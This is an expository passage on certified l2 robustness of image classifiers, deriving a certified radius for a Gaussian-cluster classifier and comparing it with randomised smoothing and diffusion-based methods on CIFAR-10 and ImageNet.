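Zhang and colleagues report that randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks achieve the best certified results against l2 perturbations. In May 2026, Emmanouilidis and colleagues reported competitive results using the cluster structure of a pretrained network's representations.

If the Gaussian that their classifier fits to class i has centre μᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ, the score of that class at a representation z is

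−(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

plus a constant for each class. Let m be the gap between the top two scores. Because the scores are quadratic, moving z by a distance r reduces the winning class's lead over any rival by at most 2ar + br². Here a depends on the slopes of the scores at z, and b on how differently they curve. The prediction therefore holds for every r below

m / (a + √(a² + bm)).

If all classes have the same covariance matrix, b is zero and the limit is m/(2a), which for two classes is the exact distance to a flat boundary. Dividing the limit by the Lipschitz constant of the network that produces the representation gives a distance for the image.

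On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues compare their method with randomised smoothing. The table gives certified accuracy at three l2 radii.

| Method | Unaltered images | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters (2026) | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (2019) | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Smoothed ensemble (2022) | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

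The comparison is imperfect because the smoothing certificates hold with a stated high probability, while the cluster method's certificates depend on an estimated Lipschitz constant. It is also hard to separate the effect of the cluster structure from that of the underlying adversarially trained network.

On ImageNet, the methods with the strongest results in the comparison first remove noise from the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They are much slower.

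| Method | l2 radius 1 | l2 radius 2 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure, with a diffusion model (2022) | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 |
| Simpler diffusion denoising (2023) | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 |
| Gaussian clusters (2026) | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 |

A certified l2 radius guarantees a much smaller distance in l-infinity, which measures the largest change to any single input value. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity distance of only 0.009, less than a third of the usual attack size of 0.031. A 224 by 224 ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity distance of about 0.0026.

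Making a classifier more robust often lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50. The classes in standard image datasets are farther apart than the usual attack sizes, so robustness to those attacks does not require this loss. On CIFAR-10, the cluster method has an accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary ResNet-50, even though it builds on a much larger pretrained model.
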